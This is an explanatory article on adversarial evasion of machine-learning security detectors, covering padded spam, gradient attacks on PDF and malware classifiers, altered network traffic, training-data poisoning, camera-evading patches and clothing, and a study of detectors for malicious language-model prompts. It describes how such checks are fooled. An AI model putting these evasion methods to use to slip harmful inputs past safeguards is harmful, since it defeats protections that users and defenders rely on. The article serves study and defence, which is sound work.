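# Inputs That Evade AI-Based Security Detectors but Would Not Fool a Human Analyst

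## What a security detector does and what it means to evade one

Many antivirus programs, spam filters, phishing filters and network monitors now use machine learning to sort harmful inputs from harmless ones. A security detector is a trained model that scores an input (a file, a web page, a message, a record of network traffic) as harmful or harmless. Attackers alter a harmful input until the model scores it as harmless, even though a human analyst, a person trained to examine inputs and decide whether they are harmful, would still recognise it as harmful. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model misjudge it. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies these inputs, developed largely around spam.

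Older antivirus products relied mainly on signatures, which are distinctive patterns extracted from captured malware and stored in a database. Park and Yener (2020) point out in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* that a signature protects only against malware that somebody has already caught and analysed. A trained model can classify a file that nobody has seen before because it uses the file's general properties. Attackers try to evade the model by changing those properties.

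### From a file to a verdict

A detector first measures properties of its input. For example, the software for *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark built from more than 3.2 million files, turns a Windows program into a list of 2,568 numbers. These record the file's size, how random its bytes look, how often each byte value occurs, which of 76 text patterns appear in it, the details of its digital signature, and which of 88 errors and warnings come up when software tries to read its structure. Each measured property is a feature, and the set of all possible lists is the feature space. The programs themselves belong to the problem space. The model works only on the list, and two quite different programs can produce much the same list.

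All of these features are static, meaning software can compute them without running the file. Other detectors run the program in a sealed test environment and record what it does, such as the files it changes and the network connections it opens. Some models take the raw bytes as input instead of hand-designed features.

The model then turns the list into a score. The model that Joyce and colleagues released consists of many small decision trees, each of which tests a few features and adds a little to the total or subtracts a little from it. A threshold converts the score into a verdict. When the threshold is set so that the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, it catches 94.48% of malicious ones.

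In that figure, "malicious" is a label based on antivirus results, not on an analyst's review of the three million files. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it, and harmless if none did on a second scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. The delay matters because 6,315 of the malicious files initially evaded all of the roughly 70 products. The benchmark keeps these files as a separate "challenge" set, on which the released model does much worse.

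### Why the threshold spares harmless inputs

A harmless input that the detector flags is a false positive, and a harmful input that it passes is a false negative. Moving the detector's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Defenders accept many false negatives to keep false positives rare, mostly because harmless inputs far outnumber harmful ones, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms.

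*Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that harmless files on a network outnumber malicious ones by about 80 to 1. Given 80,000 harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones, a detector with the EMBER2024 figures would raise about 945 correct alarms and 800 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be wrong. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the false alarms would drop to 80, and at 0.001%, to fewer than one. Nguyen and colleagues say that working deployments usually tolerate a rate of at most 0.1%, and that 0.001% or less is preferred.

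A detector this strict about false alarms misses more malware. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, on a collection of 20 million files from the security company Sophos, Nguyen and colleagues expected earlier methods to catch 69% of the malware, while their own best method caught 80%. The files it missed had not been altered to evade detection. They also found that earlier studies had often overstated their detectors' performance by choosing the threshold on the same files they used for the final test. A defender has to set the threshold beforehand, on other data, without knowing whether the false positive rate will stay the same on new files.

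The two kinds of error are also unequal in email filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated losing a legitimate message as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as delivering a spam message.

To evade a detector, a malicious file only has to look slightly less suspicious than the threshold, and a threshold that spares nearly every harmless file leaves the attacker a wide margin. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a 2005 study by Lowd and Meek of filters trained on Hotmail messages, found that cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 5% made the filters easier to evade.

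### What counts as evasion

An evasion attack alters a harmful input so that a trained detector lets it through, without changing the detector itself. The alteration is called a perturbation.

In poisoning, by contrast, the attacker changes the model by adding misleading examples to its training data. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, added altered malware falsely labeled "harmless" to a training set, in an amount equal to only 0.5% of the data. The share of altered malware that got past the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Spam researchers of the early 2000s often used "poisoning" to mean adding innocent words to a message to get it delivered, which is evasion.

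Evasion is harder to distinguish from ordinary concealment. Someone who encrypts a malicious file hides its contents from every inspector, human or machine, until something decrypts it. Evasion in the narrower sense can leave the harmful content in plain view and aim to change how the model weighs it. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) drew roughly this line between tricks that stop a filter from reading the words, such as encoding or splitting them, and "statistical" attacks that add material to shift the filter's calculation. The two can overlap. Packing a program, which means compressing it so that it unpacks itself when run, hides its code and also changes many of its features. It was the most consistently effective alteration in one early set of experiments that Košťál and Jureček review.

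Evasion also requires that the detector caught the original input, a condition that published figures sometimes miss. Košťál and Jureček report that 98.35% of the altered files in one of their two collections evaded an older EMBER detector, but that detector had recognised only 42.1% of the files before alteration. Most of the "evasions" in that collection were therefore false negatives from the start, so the 98.35% is a poor measure of what the alterations achieved.

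### The attacker's problem

The task has a compact mathematical form. Let x be the original harmful input, f(x) the detector's score for it, and A(x) the set of altered versions that the attacker is able and willing to use. The attacker tries to

minimise f(x′) over all x′ in A(x),

and succeeds if the lowest score found is not above the threshold.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper reposted in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues defined the allowed set as every x′ within a distance d_max of x. For spam, the distance might be the number of words changed. In their experiment on malicious PDFs, it was the number of structural keywords added. They allowed only additions because removing parts of a PDF tends to break it. They also explained that the attacker should push the score as far below the threshold as possible, because a defender can catch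 a sample just below it by lowering the threshold slightly.

Dalvi and colleagues had set the problem up the other way round, with an attacker who looks for the cheapest alteration that gets a message past the detector. The attacker makes that alteration only if it costs less than a delivered message is worth. For example, a spammer gains nothing from delivering a message too mangled to sell the product.

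Neither version includes a term representing a person, so whether a person would still recognise the harm depends entirely on what A(x) contains. Specifying what belongs in that set is harder than writing the symbol for it. For programs, A(x) has to exclude every change that stops the program from working, which rules out most changes to its bytes.

### A filter with ten words

A toy spam filter is enough to show the mechanism. It adds up a weight for each word it recognises, adds a fixed bias of −1.5, and flags any message that scores above 0. A scam contains three suspicious words with weights of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0:

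2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 3.0

The filter blocks it. The scammer then adds seven harmless words, each with a weight of −0.5:

3.0 + 7 × (−0.5) = −0.5

The message now passes. Six words would have brought the score to exactly 0, which is just enough to pass. The scammer's original text is all still there, including the three suspicious words, so a reader sees the same scam with some stray words attached.

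Real filters of the period worked much like this. In a naive Bayes filter, as Lowd and Meek describe it, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. With natural logarithms, a word about seven times as common in spam has a weight of 2.0, and a word about 1.6 times as common in legitimate mail has a weight of −0.5. The filter is "naive" because it assumes that, within each class of mail, words occur independently of one another. Harmless words can therefore cancel suspicious ones wherever they appear in the message, even if they are unrelated to its content.

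In the toy example, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the detector easier to evade. If the owner loses a few real messages and raises the threshold from 0 to 1, adding four words is enough to evade the detector.

### What the attacker knows

The scammer in the example knew which words carried negative weights. An attack with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. It is almost trivial against a filter that only adds up weights, because the attacker can add the most negative words first. Dalvi and colleagues gave their simulated spammer full knowledge of the filter and let it add up to 20 words to each message. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it.

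For more complicated models, the attacker can use the gradient, which gives the direction in feature space in which the score falls fastest. Biggio and colleagues took small steps in that direction, recomputed the gradient after each one, and stopped at the distance limit. With detectors set to a 0.5% false positive rate, adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious PDF nearly always got it past a linear model. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, partly because their score was almost flat far from the threshold, which left the search no slope to follow. Many more attacks succeeded once Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files.

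Few attackers have a copy of the model. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and observe the answers. Some systems return a score, from which the attacker can tell whether a change helped. Others return only a verdict, which *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats as a separate, harder case. To measure how much these answers help an attacker, Lowd and Meek estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter and a "maximum entropy" filter, which also adds up weights but learns them differently.

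| Attacker's access | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages sent) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages sent) |
|---|---|---|
| No answers, words chosen from public text collections | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Verdicts, quick search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Verdicts, thorough search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, with 31% fewer false negatives. But it was far easier to evade once the attacker could query it, because it gave some words very large weights.

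Sending tens of thousands of test messages is expensive and conspicuous. An attacker can instead train a substitute detector, often called a surrogate, on similar data, develop the attack against it, and rely on the attack transferring to the real target. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 files, labelled with the target's verdicts, and evaded the target nearly as often as they did with full knowledge of it. Attacks do not always transfer this well. Košťál and Jureček cite an attack program that learned to evade an EMBER detector 53.84% of the time, but evaded a different research model only 11.41% of the time and commercial antivirus products 2.31% of the time on average.

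Biggio and Roli (2017) observe in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that even a black-box attacker must have at least some idea of what kind of features the detector uses. For example, adding code that never runs does nothing against a detector that monitors only what a program does.

### From spam to images

Spammers were probing filters before academics wrote about it. In his essay *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003), the programmer who had popularised statistical spam filtering, wrote that spammers could only add more good words or use fewer bad ones, and that neither was working yet. The first experiments, in 2004, partly supported this. At a conference at MIT, John Graham-Cumming, who had written a spam filter, described adding random words to a spam message. Graham-Cumming (2006) later recalled in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that 0.04% of the altered messages got through. Using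 feedback from 10,000 messages sent to a single user, he found a small set of words that worked, but he called the method impractical. Wittel and Wu instead added 100 common English words to a short spam message. One filter accepted 943 of 1,000 variants as legitimate, and another accepted none. Dalvi and colleagues' game between filter and spammer also dates from 2004.

For some time afterwards, many researchers hoped that only simple linear models were vulnerable. In 2013, according to Biggio and Roli, the developers of one PDF detector reported that only 0.025% of malicious files evaded a nonlinear model under their most aggressive attack, and they attributed this to the model's mathematical complexity. The gradient attack that Biggio and colleagues published that year showed that nonlinear models could be evaded too. The earlier attack was suited to linear models and too weak against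 nonlinear ones.

In parallel, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in image recognition, in work that Biggio and Roli date to 2014. They were studying what a neural network had learned about objects, not security, and searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer. The changes they found were almost invisible, although they had expected to see the object or its background change. That result made adversarial examples famous, but it also led to what Biggio and Roli consider a misconception, that an adversarial example has to be a tiny change. A spammer, for example, can add a whole paragraph to a message as long as it still works as an advertisement.

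## What it means to say that a human would not be fooled

It is easy to say that padded spam fools the filter but not a human. The claim is less clear for other attacks because it depends on which human is meant, how much the attacker may change, and who decides whether the input was harmful.

### The analyst, the recipient and the bystander

People other than the analyst may also see a harmful input. The recipient is the person the attacker aims it at, such as the reader of a phishing page (a fake page built to collect passwords). A bystander, such as a shopper who walks past someone in an oddly patterned shirt, only glances at it.

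A phisher has to deceive the recipient, who would otherwise not type in a password. The phisher can succeed even if an analyst would recognise the page at once, because often no analyst sees it before the passwords arrive. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement on online platforms, where software screens every post and may refer doubtful ones to human moderators. A post that the software confidently scores as harmless goes straight to its readers. Saying that an attack "would not fool an analyst" therefore usually means that an analyst would recognise it if they looked.

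Some attackers do not need to deceive any person. Yang and colleagues studied abusive messages embedded in harmless text, where the sender wants the recipient to understand the abuse. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match. The streamer crops or re-films the picture to get it past copyright-matching software, and viewers willingly accept the altered picture because they want to see the fight.

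Another of their examples is a recording that gives a voice assistant a command, such as to unlock a door, but must sound innocent enough that nobody in the room becomes suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues add that this is only worth the trouble if the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud.

### What the alteration has to leave intact

An alteration is imperceptible if a person cannot tell the altered input from the original. It preserves meaning if a person still understands the same thing from the input, even if the change is obvious. It preserves function if the input still does what it did before, as when an altered program still steals the same files, and checking this may not involve a person.

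Image research mostly aims at imperceptibility, which it expresses as a limit on distance:

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original picture as a list of pixel values, δ is the change, and ε is a small number. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, may be the largest change to any one pixel, the number of pixels changed, or the straight-line distance between the original and altered lists. The main advantage of this test is that an altered picture close enough to one labelled a cat is still a cat, so a computer can test a model on thousands of altered pictures without asking a person to label them. Gilmer and colleagues, one of whom had helped to introduce this test, recall that its inventors meant it as a toy problem and hoped that the solutions would carry over to other problems.

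The distance between two pictures is a poor measure of how different they look to people. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a large change by any of these measures, but people hardly notice it. Two pictures at the same distance from an original can also look very different from each other. Researchers can instead test perception directly. *IAP* (2025) reports a study in which 28 people with a background in machine learning saw pairs of pictures and said which one, if either, was altered. They spotted the paper's near-invisible patches 4.2% of the time and those of a comparison method 94.5% of the time. These viewers could compare the altered picture with the original, which an analyst or a passer-by can seldom do.

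In security, an altered input usually has to keep its original meaning or function. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system where an attacker's only sensible option was a change that people couldn't distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. Subtlety can help attackers, for instance by delaying discovery, but they can give it up when it gets in the way. Many attackers also have no fixed original to stay close to. A malware author can write a new program from scratch, and someone who steals a phone that unlocks by face recognition can show it anything.

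A model defended against one kind of change that would not fool a human can still fail against another. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defended model for recognising handwritten digits, which its makers had trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. They altered only the background, leaving the digit plainly legible, and the model withstood none of these attacks. Drawing a line across the picture also worked, after a median of six tries.

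For programs, distance is even less informative. Changing a single byte can stop a program from working, while packing it changes most of its bytes without changing its behaviour.

### Who or what supplies the correct answer

Nobody can call a model's answer wrong without having a right one. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, call the source of the right answer the oracle. If f₁ is the model and f₂ the oracle, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example when

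f₁(x′) ≠ f₁(x), f₂(x′) = f₂(x), and d₂(x, x′) < δ₂,

where d₂ measures difference as the oracle perceives it, and δ₂ is a small limit. The model changes its answer, the oracle does not, and the oracle sees little difference between the two inputs. Someone reading a handwritten zero ignores the background, for example, so for that reader a change to the background is no difference at all.

The oracle is usually a group of people for pictures, but for malicious PDFs it can be a virtual machine, a simulated computer that opens the file and records what happens. In the lecture slides *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*, Evans (2017) asked "Do Humans Matter?" and presented the PDF case as a disagreement between two machines. The project's software made random changes to 500 malicious PDFs. An entirely automatic oracle opened the variants in a vulnerable version of Adobe Reader,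 and the software discarded any that no longer made the network connections that indicated malicious behavior. According to Wang, Gao and Qi, the software found an evasive version of every file for both of the detectors it attacked.

A detector is still useful even when a virtual machine gives the right answer, because the virtual machine is slow and expensive to run, as Wang, Gao and Qi point out. Other experiments rely on verdicts from existing software, as the EMBER2024 benchmark does with antivirus products.

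Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that an adversarial example is an input that causes a mistake, whether or not people would make the same one. For example, a program that tests whether numbers are prime should give the true answer even if a hurried person would guess wrong. On this view, "a human would not be fooled" is a separate claim that needs evidence about people.

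### How a person and a model can differ

A human–model mismatch occurs when a person would judge an input correctly but the model does not. It can arise in three ways.

A model may process something that a person does not see. Wang, Gao and Qi mention spam with extra words in a tiny font, which the filter counts but the reader never notices. They also proved that a model can be open to attack if it relies on even one feature that the oracle, here the human reader, ignores.

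Alternatively, the detector and the analyst may see the same thing but weigh it differently. For example, attackers can change a program's features by adding code that does nothing. In *Can You See It?* (2024), Soi, Regano and colleagues argue that a detector treats this code as ordinary, whereas an expert finds it suspicious because it has no purpose. This was the premise of a survey they were planning, not a result. Since the early 2020s, experiments on analysts have begun to test such differences.

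A person may also see something that the model loses. Moderation systems generally convert a message into a sequence of text fragments, which discards much of its layout and emphasis. Yang and colleagues used layout and emphasis to make abusive words stand out from the harmless text around them. People recognised the abuse in over 86% of cases, while thirteen moderation systems detected less than 1%.

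Removing invisible text, or giving the model a picture of the message, may help when the detector and the human have different information. Neither helps with the do-nothing code, which is already visible to both the detector and the expert.

### A packed program

An analyst who opens a packed file sees mostly unreadable data, because the code stays compressed or encrypted until the program runs. Ordinary developers also pack their software to speed up downloads or protect their code from copying, so *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) warns against inferring malice from packing alone.

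Without tools, the analyst cannot tell what the packed program does, but can avoid being fooled by withholding judgement until they have run it in a test environment or stepped through it with a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its memory. This takes longer with packed malware, which often contains countermeasures against such tools, as *An Efficient Multi-Step Framework for Malware Packing Identification* (2022) notes. For packed programs, the claim that a human would not be fooled therefore holds only if the analyst has the right tools and enough time to use them.

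The detector may not be judging the hidden code either. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained malware classifiers on different mixtures of packed and unpacked files, then examined the features that mattered most. About 85–90% of these features reflected traces of packing, file metadata, or stray fragments of text rather than malicious behaviour. This can happen when packing is more common among malicious files, as in their main dataset, where all 33,681 malicious files were packed but about a quarter of the 17,043 harmless files were not.

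*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) explains that common packers leave parts of a file untouched, and a classifier can still use those parts. The classifier can therefore label a packed file correctly without any information about what the program does, even when an analyst cannot read the file unaided.

### Network traffic

An analyst sees network traffic only through a tool, as a list of packets, a chart or an alert, and the detector often works from a summary too. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system that groups packets into flows, calculates statistics for each flow, such as the average gap between packets, and gives those numbers to the model.

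"Imperceptible" is hard to define for a change to a traffic statistic such as an average gap. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) uses permissibility instead, meaning that the traffic follows the network's protocols. Attack methods designed for pictures often ignore such rules. Sheatsley (2021) found in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* that up to 82% of the adversarial examples that leading methods produced for network and phishing data broke the constraints of those domains. Such an example may fool the model but be useless to an attacker, because no real traffic or web page has that combination of features.

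Altered traffic also has to still carry out the attack. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore altered the packets themselves and trained their attack program to avoid changes that would weaken the attack. The targeted detectors judge traffic by properties such as packet sizes and delays and ignore the contents, so they can work on encrypted traffic. The program evaded six detectors across 80 attack scenarios, with a success rate above 96.65%.

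An analyst who saw only the same sizes and delays as the detector might also be misled. One who could read the contents or inspect the machine under attack would have better evidence. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people would also struggle to distinguish the most natural-looking altered traffic from real traffic, but they judge realism by statistical similarity to real traffic, which does not test human judgement.

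### A patch that hides its wearer from a camera

A person detector is a model that finds people in camera images. It does not assess whether they intend harm, but an intruder benefits from a missed detection much as a malware author does. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, the original study of patches against such detectors, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a printed pattern about 40 cm square to be held in front of the body. They repeatedly adjusted its pixels to lower the detector's score, while keeping to printable colours.

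On test photographs with the patch added digitally, the share of people detected fell from 100% to 26.46%. The starting figure is 100% because Thys and colleagues treated the detector's own output on the unaltered photographs as correct. A patch of random noise reduced the share only to 87.14%, so the pattern mattered much more than covering part of the body. A printed patch also generally worked on video if the person held it in the right place.

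The patch is easy to see, but it preserves meaning because anyone who looks at the picture sees a person holding a patterned board. A guard watching the screen would not be fooled, but a site that relies on the detector to raise the alarm may have nobody watching. A bystander would also see the person and might find the board strange. Researchers make different assumptions about how strange such patches look. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) assumes that patch-like objects such as posters and papers blend into everyday surroundings, while *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) expects an unnatural print on a T-shirt to draw comments.

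The 2019 patch does poorly in recent tests. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several patterns in simulated scenes, using a later detector, YOLOv5. The original patch hid its wearer 12.6% of the time, about as often as random camouflage (12.8%). Repeating the patch over the whole outfit raised the rate to 62.1%, and their own full-body camouflage reached 97.5%.

Real clothes can also hide people from detectors. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed a shirt and trousers and filmed two people wearing them. The clothes hid the wearer from an undefended detector in 96.06% of images, and from each of nine defended versions in more than 64.84%. Zhang and colleagues did not try to make the pattern look natural. Wang, Long and colleagues did, but their reported success rates are for detectors and do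 not show what a passer-by would notice. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead keep the patches hidden from bystanders until the wearer heats them, after which they appear within 50 seconds.

### A page that deceives model and recipient alike

Suppose someone copies a bank's login page so well that both the detector and a customer accept it. The page is still harmful because it sends the customer's password to a thief. An analyst can establish this by checking the page's address and where it sends the data, so the page would not fool a human analyst even though it fools the customer.

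A phishing page that the detector misses is an evasion attack if the thief altered an earlier version that the detector had caught. Otherwise, it is an ordinary false negative. The customer's mistake doesn't affect this classification, but studies of phishing victims are needed to find out how well the page fools people.

Attackers have reason to prefer inputs that fool people as well as the model. Gilmer and colleagues consider an intruder who has to get past both a face-recognition system and a guard. They argue that the intruder would rather wear a good prosthetic disguise, which fools both, than the specially printed glasses that earlier researchers used to fool such systems. An input that fools only the model is most useful when no person is checking, or when the people who see it don't object.

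### How much time the analyst has

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Alterations designed to mislead computer models also influenced these people's choices. The alterations were visible but small enough that a person with unlimited time would still name the original object, and the researchers took the original label as correct. Whether a picture misleads a person can therefore depend on how long they look at it.

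Analysts have far more than a fraction of a second, and they examine programs and messages rather than pictures of pets, so the experiment does not measure how often they err. It does show why a claim that "a human would not be fooled" should specify how much time the human has. An unhurried analyst with proper tools is the better judge of whether a file is harmful, because what the file does does not depend on how busy anyone is. But whether human review would stop an attack depends on what a hurried analyst with a queue of other alerts would notice.

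Soi and colleagues planned to measure this by setting a time limit for each piece of code and recruiting people with different levels of experience. They expected more time and more expertise to improve detection. If they are right, a study that gives experts unlimited time will overestimate how many attacks those experts would catch on an ordinary working day.

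## Why a model relies on signs that people ignore

Four steps connect the way a detector learns to the attacks that exploit it:

1. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label.
2. An attacker can change some of these features without harming the purpose of the attack.
3. People judge an input more by what it does or means.
4. An attacker can therefore change the model's verdict and leave a person's verdict as it was.

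This argument fits spam filters that add up word weights well. Its steps need more support when applied to programs and network traffic, and much of the best-known evidence comes from pictures of animals and vehicles.

### What training rewards

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on labelled examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out the simplest case. The model chooses between two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of

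b + Σ w_f · f(x),

where f(x) is the value of a feature, w_f is its weight and b is a fixed bias. Training minimises the average of

−y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)).

Giving a feature a positive weight lowers this average if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning the feature tends to agree with the label. The formula includes nothing else about the feature, such as whether it is part of what makes a file harmful or whether somebody could easily alter it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had already pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that ordinary training does not require a model to resist altered inputs, so developers have to build that requirement into the procedure.

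This describes the training rule well, but it is a less reliable guide to what a finished detector uses, which also depends on the features its designers chose to measure and the patterns that happen to be in the data. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) used 210 malicious and 210 harmless programs to estimate how much each byte contributed to the scores of two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes. The section holding the program's code accounted for 48–55% of the total. The unused gaps that a compiler leaves between sections accounted for 26% in one network and 41% in the other for harmless files, and about 10% for malicious ones.

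A model that uses these gaps is relying on a sign that has no bearing on whether a program is harmful. But the networks gave more weight to the code than to the gaps, which weakens the claim that such models ignore behaviour altogether. The sample was small, though, and a high contribution from the code section does not show that a network identified what the code does.

### Shortcuts from the training collection

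A feature can predict the label throughout a training set and still have nothing to do with the task. Researchers call a model's reliance on such a feature shortcut learning. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) found a clear case among detectors of malicious Android apps.

Many researchers take their apps from AndroZoo, an archive that held more than 11 million at the time. Roughly 80% of the archive's apps came from Google's own store, but 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus products came from Chinese app markets. A researcher who overlooks this difference will collect mostly apps from Google's store as harmless examples and mostly apps from Chinese markets as malware.

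Arp and colleagues trained two detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese markets. The detectors caught 96.4% and 88.3% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, the figures fell to 84.6% and 73.4%. The web address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detectors had partly learned where an app came from. The figures may also have fallen because malware that gets into Google's store has presumably survived some screening and may be harder to recognise.

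Correcting one imbalance in the training data can expose another. Mohammed and Zhang trained their malware classifiers on six mixtures of files. When all the harmless files were unpacked and all the malicious ones packed, the strongest sign was usually a short byte sequence that a common compiler produces and that packing hides. After the researchers added packed harmless files, the classifiers relied instead on fragments of digital certificates, which software publishers use to sign their programs. In one run, the top fragment occurred in 63% of the harmless files and 4% of the malicious ones. Certificate fragments remained the strongest signs even when every file was packed. Such a fragment shows only that certificate text is present, whereas an analyst would want to know whose signature it is and whether it is valid.

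Newer detectors have the same weakness. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied detectors that use a language model's internal signals as it processes a prompt to judge whether the prompt is malicious, meaning written to make a language model misbehave. Fomin assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. Several collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the collection.

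When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, one detector ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin tested it on collections left out of its training, the figure fell to 91.2%. A separate model identified a prompt's collection with 96.6% accuracy. Collections with only malicious or only harmless prompts don't fully explain the problem, because performance also dropped on collections that contained both.

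### Non-robust features

Other features go on predicting the label in new data, yet a small change can reverse them. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input:

average of [ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Here δ is the change and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

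Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks learn from such features by building a training set in which almost nothing else could help. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a target class at random, altered the picture very slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and labelled it accordingly. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

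The new network got 63.3% of the test pictures right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The visible objects in its training pictures had almost no relation to the labels, so it must have learned mainly from the alterations. In a harder version, all the pictures in a class, such as dogs, received the same wrong label. A network that relied on visible shapes would get nearly every ordinary picture wrong, but the network trained on these pictures still got 43.7% right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got broadly similar results.

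| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs), Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Non-robust features would also explain why an attack developed on one model often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool one network. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by that network's adversarial examples. Models trained on similar data probably pick up similar non-robust features, which would help an attacker who practises on a substitute detector.

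Ilyas and colleagues allowed that adversarial examples might have other causes, and Crawford and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked how far each successful adversarial example moved the copies' outputs. When each pixel value could change by at most 1/255 of its range, 64.3% of the examples moved the copies less than a tenth as far as a real change of class would, compared with only 0.2% when the limit was 8/255. Crawford and colleagues call examples that leave the copies almost unmoved "adversarial bugs", because they exploit quirks of one trained model. A network trained on examples designed not to carry over to other networks reached only 11.3% accuracy, close to guessing, so those alterations contained little that was useful for recognising ordinary pictures.

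Researchers also disagree about whether non-robust features carry real information about the object. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested these features with self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in hidden parts. With the least favourable method, CIFAR-10 pictures reduced to their non-robust features gave 31% of the accuracy that ordinary pictures gave, while pictures reduced to robust features gave 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training.

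If so, the claim that training rewards any predictive feature applies most strongly to training on labels, which is how most detectors learn. But Li and colleagues extracted both sets of features from networks trained on labels, and a self-supervised model may have non-robust features of its own.

### What an attacker can change

Any pixel in a digital image can take any value and the result is still an image, so image researchers can treat every non-robust feature as open to attack. The argument is weakest for security detectors, because attackers have much less freedom to change the input.

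An attacker can change some features without affecting what a program does, such as the contents of unused gaps in its file or a web address that an app mentions but never visits. Other features come from the harm itself. Ransomware has to encrypt its victim's files, so an attacker facing a detector that looks for mass encryption may be able to slow the encryption down or disguise it, but cannot give it up.

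Many features fall between these extremes. Attackers can add keywords to a malicious PDF but cannot safely remove those already there, and they often cannot change one traffic statistic without changing another.

An attacker cannot always exploit a shortcut, either. The Android detectors missed more of the malware in Google's store, but nobody had altered that malware to evade them. To exploit a shortcut, an attacker has to discover it and reproduce the sign that the model associates with harmless inputs, and the sign has to carry enough weight to change the model's output. The difficulty depends on what the detector measures. Text that resembles a certificate is easy to produce, but a publisher's valid signature requires the publisher's secret key, so a detector that checks the signature is much harder to mislead than one that only registers the text.

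### What people go by

Some evidence from pictures suggests that people share ways of judging that models lack. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared the mistakes that people and models made on blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted pictures. Two people were more likely to go wrong on the same pictures than a person and a model were, and no model came close to the overall level of agreement among people. On moderately distorted pictures, however, several models chose the same wrong answer as a person nearly as often as another person did.

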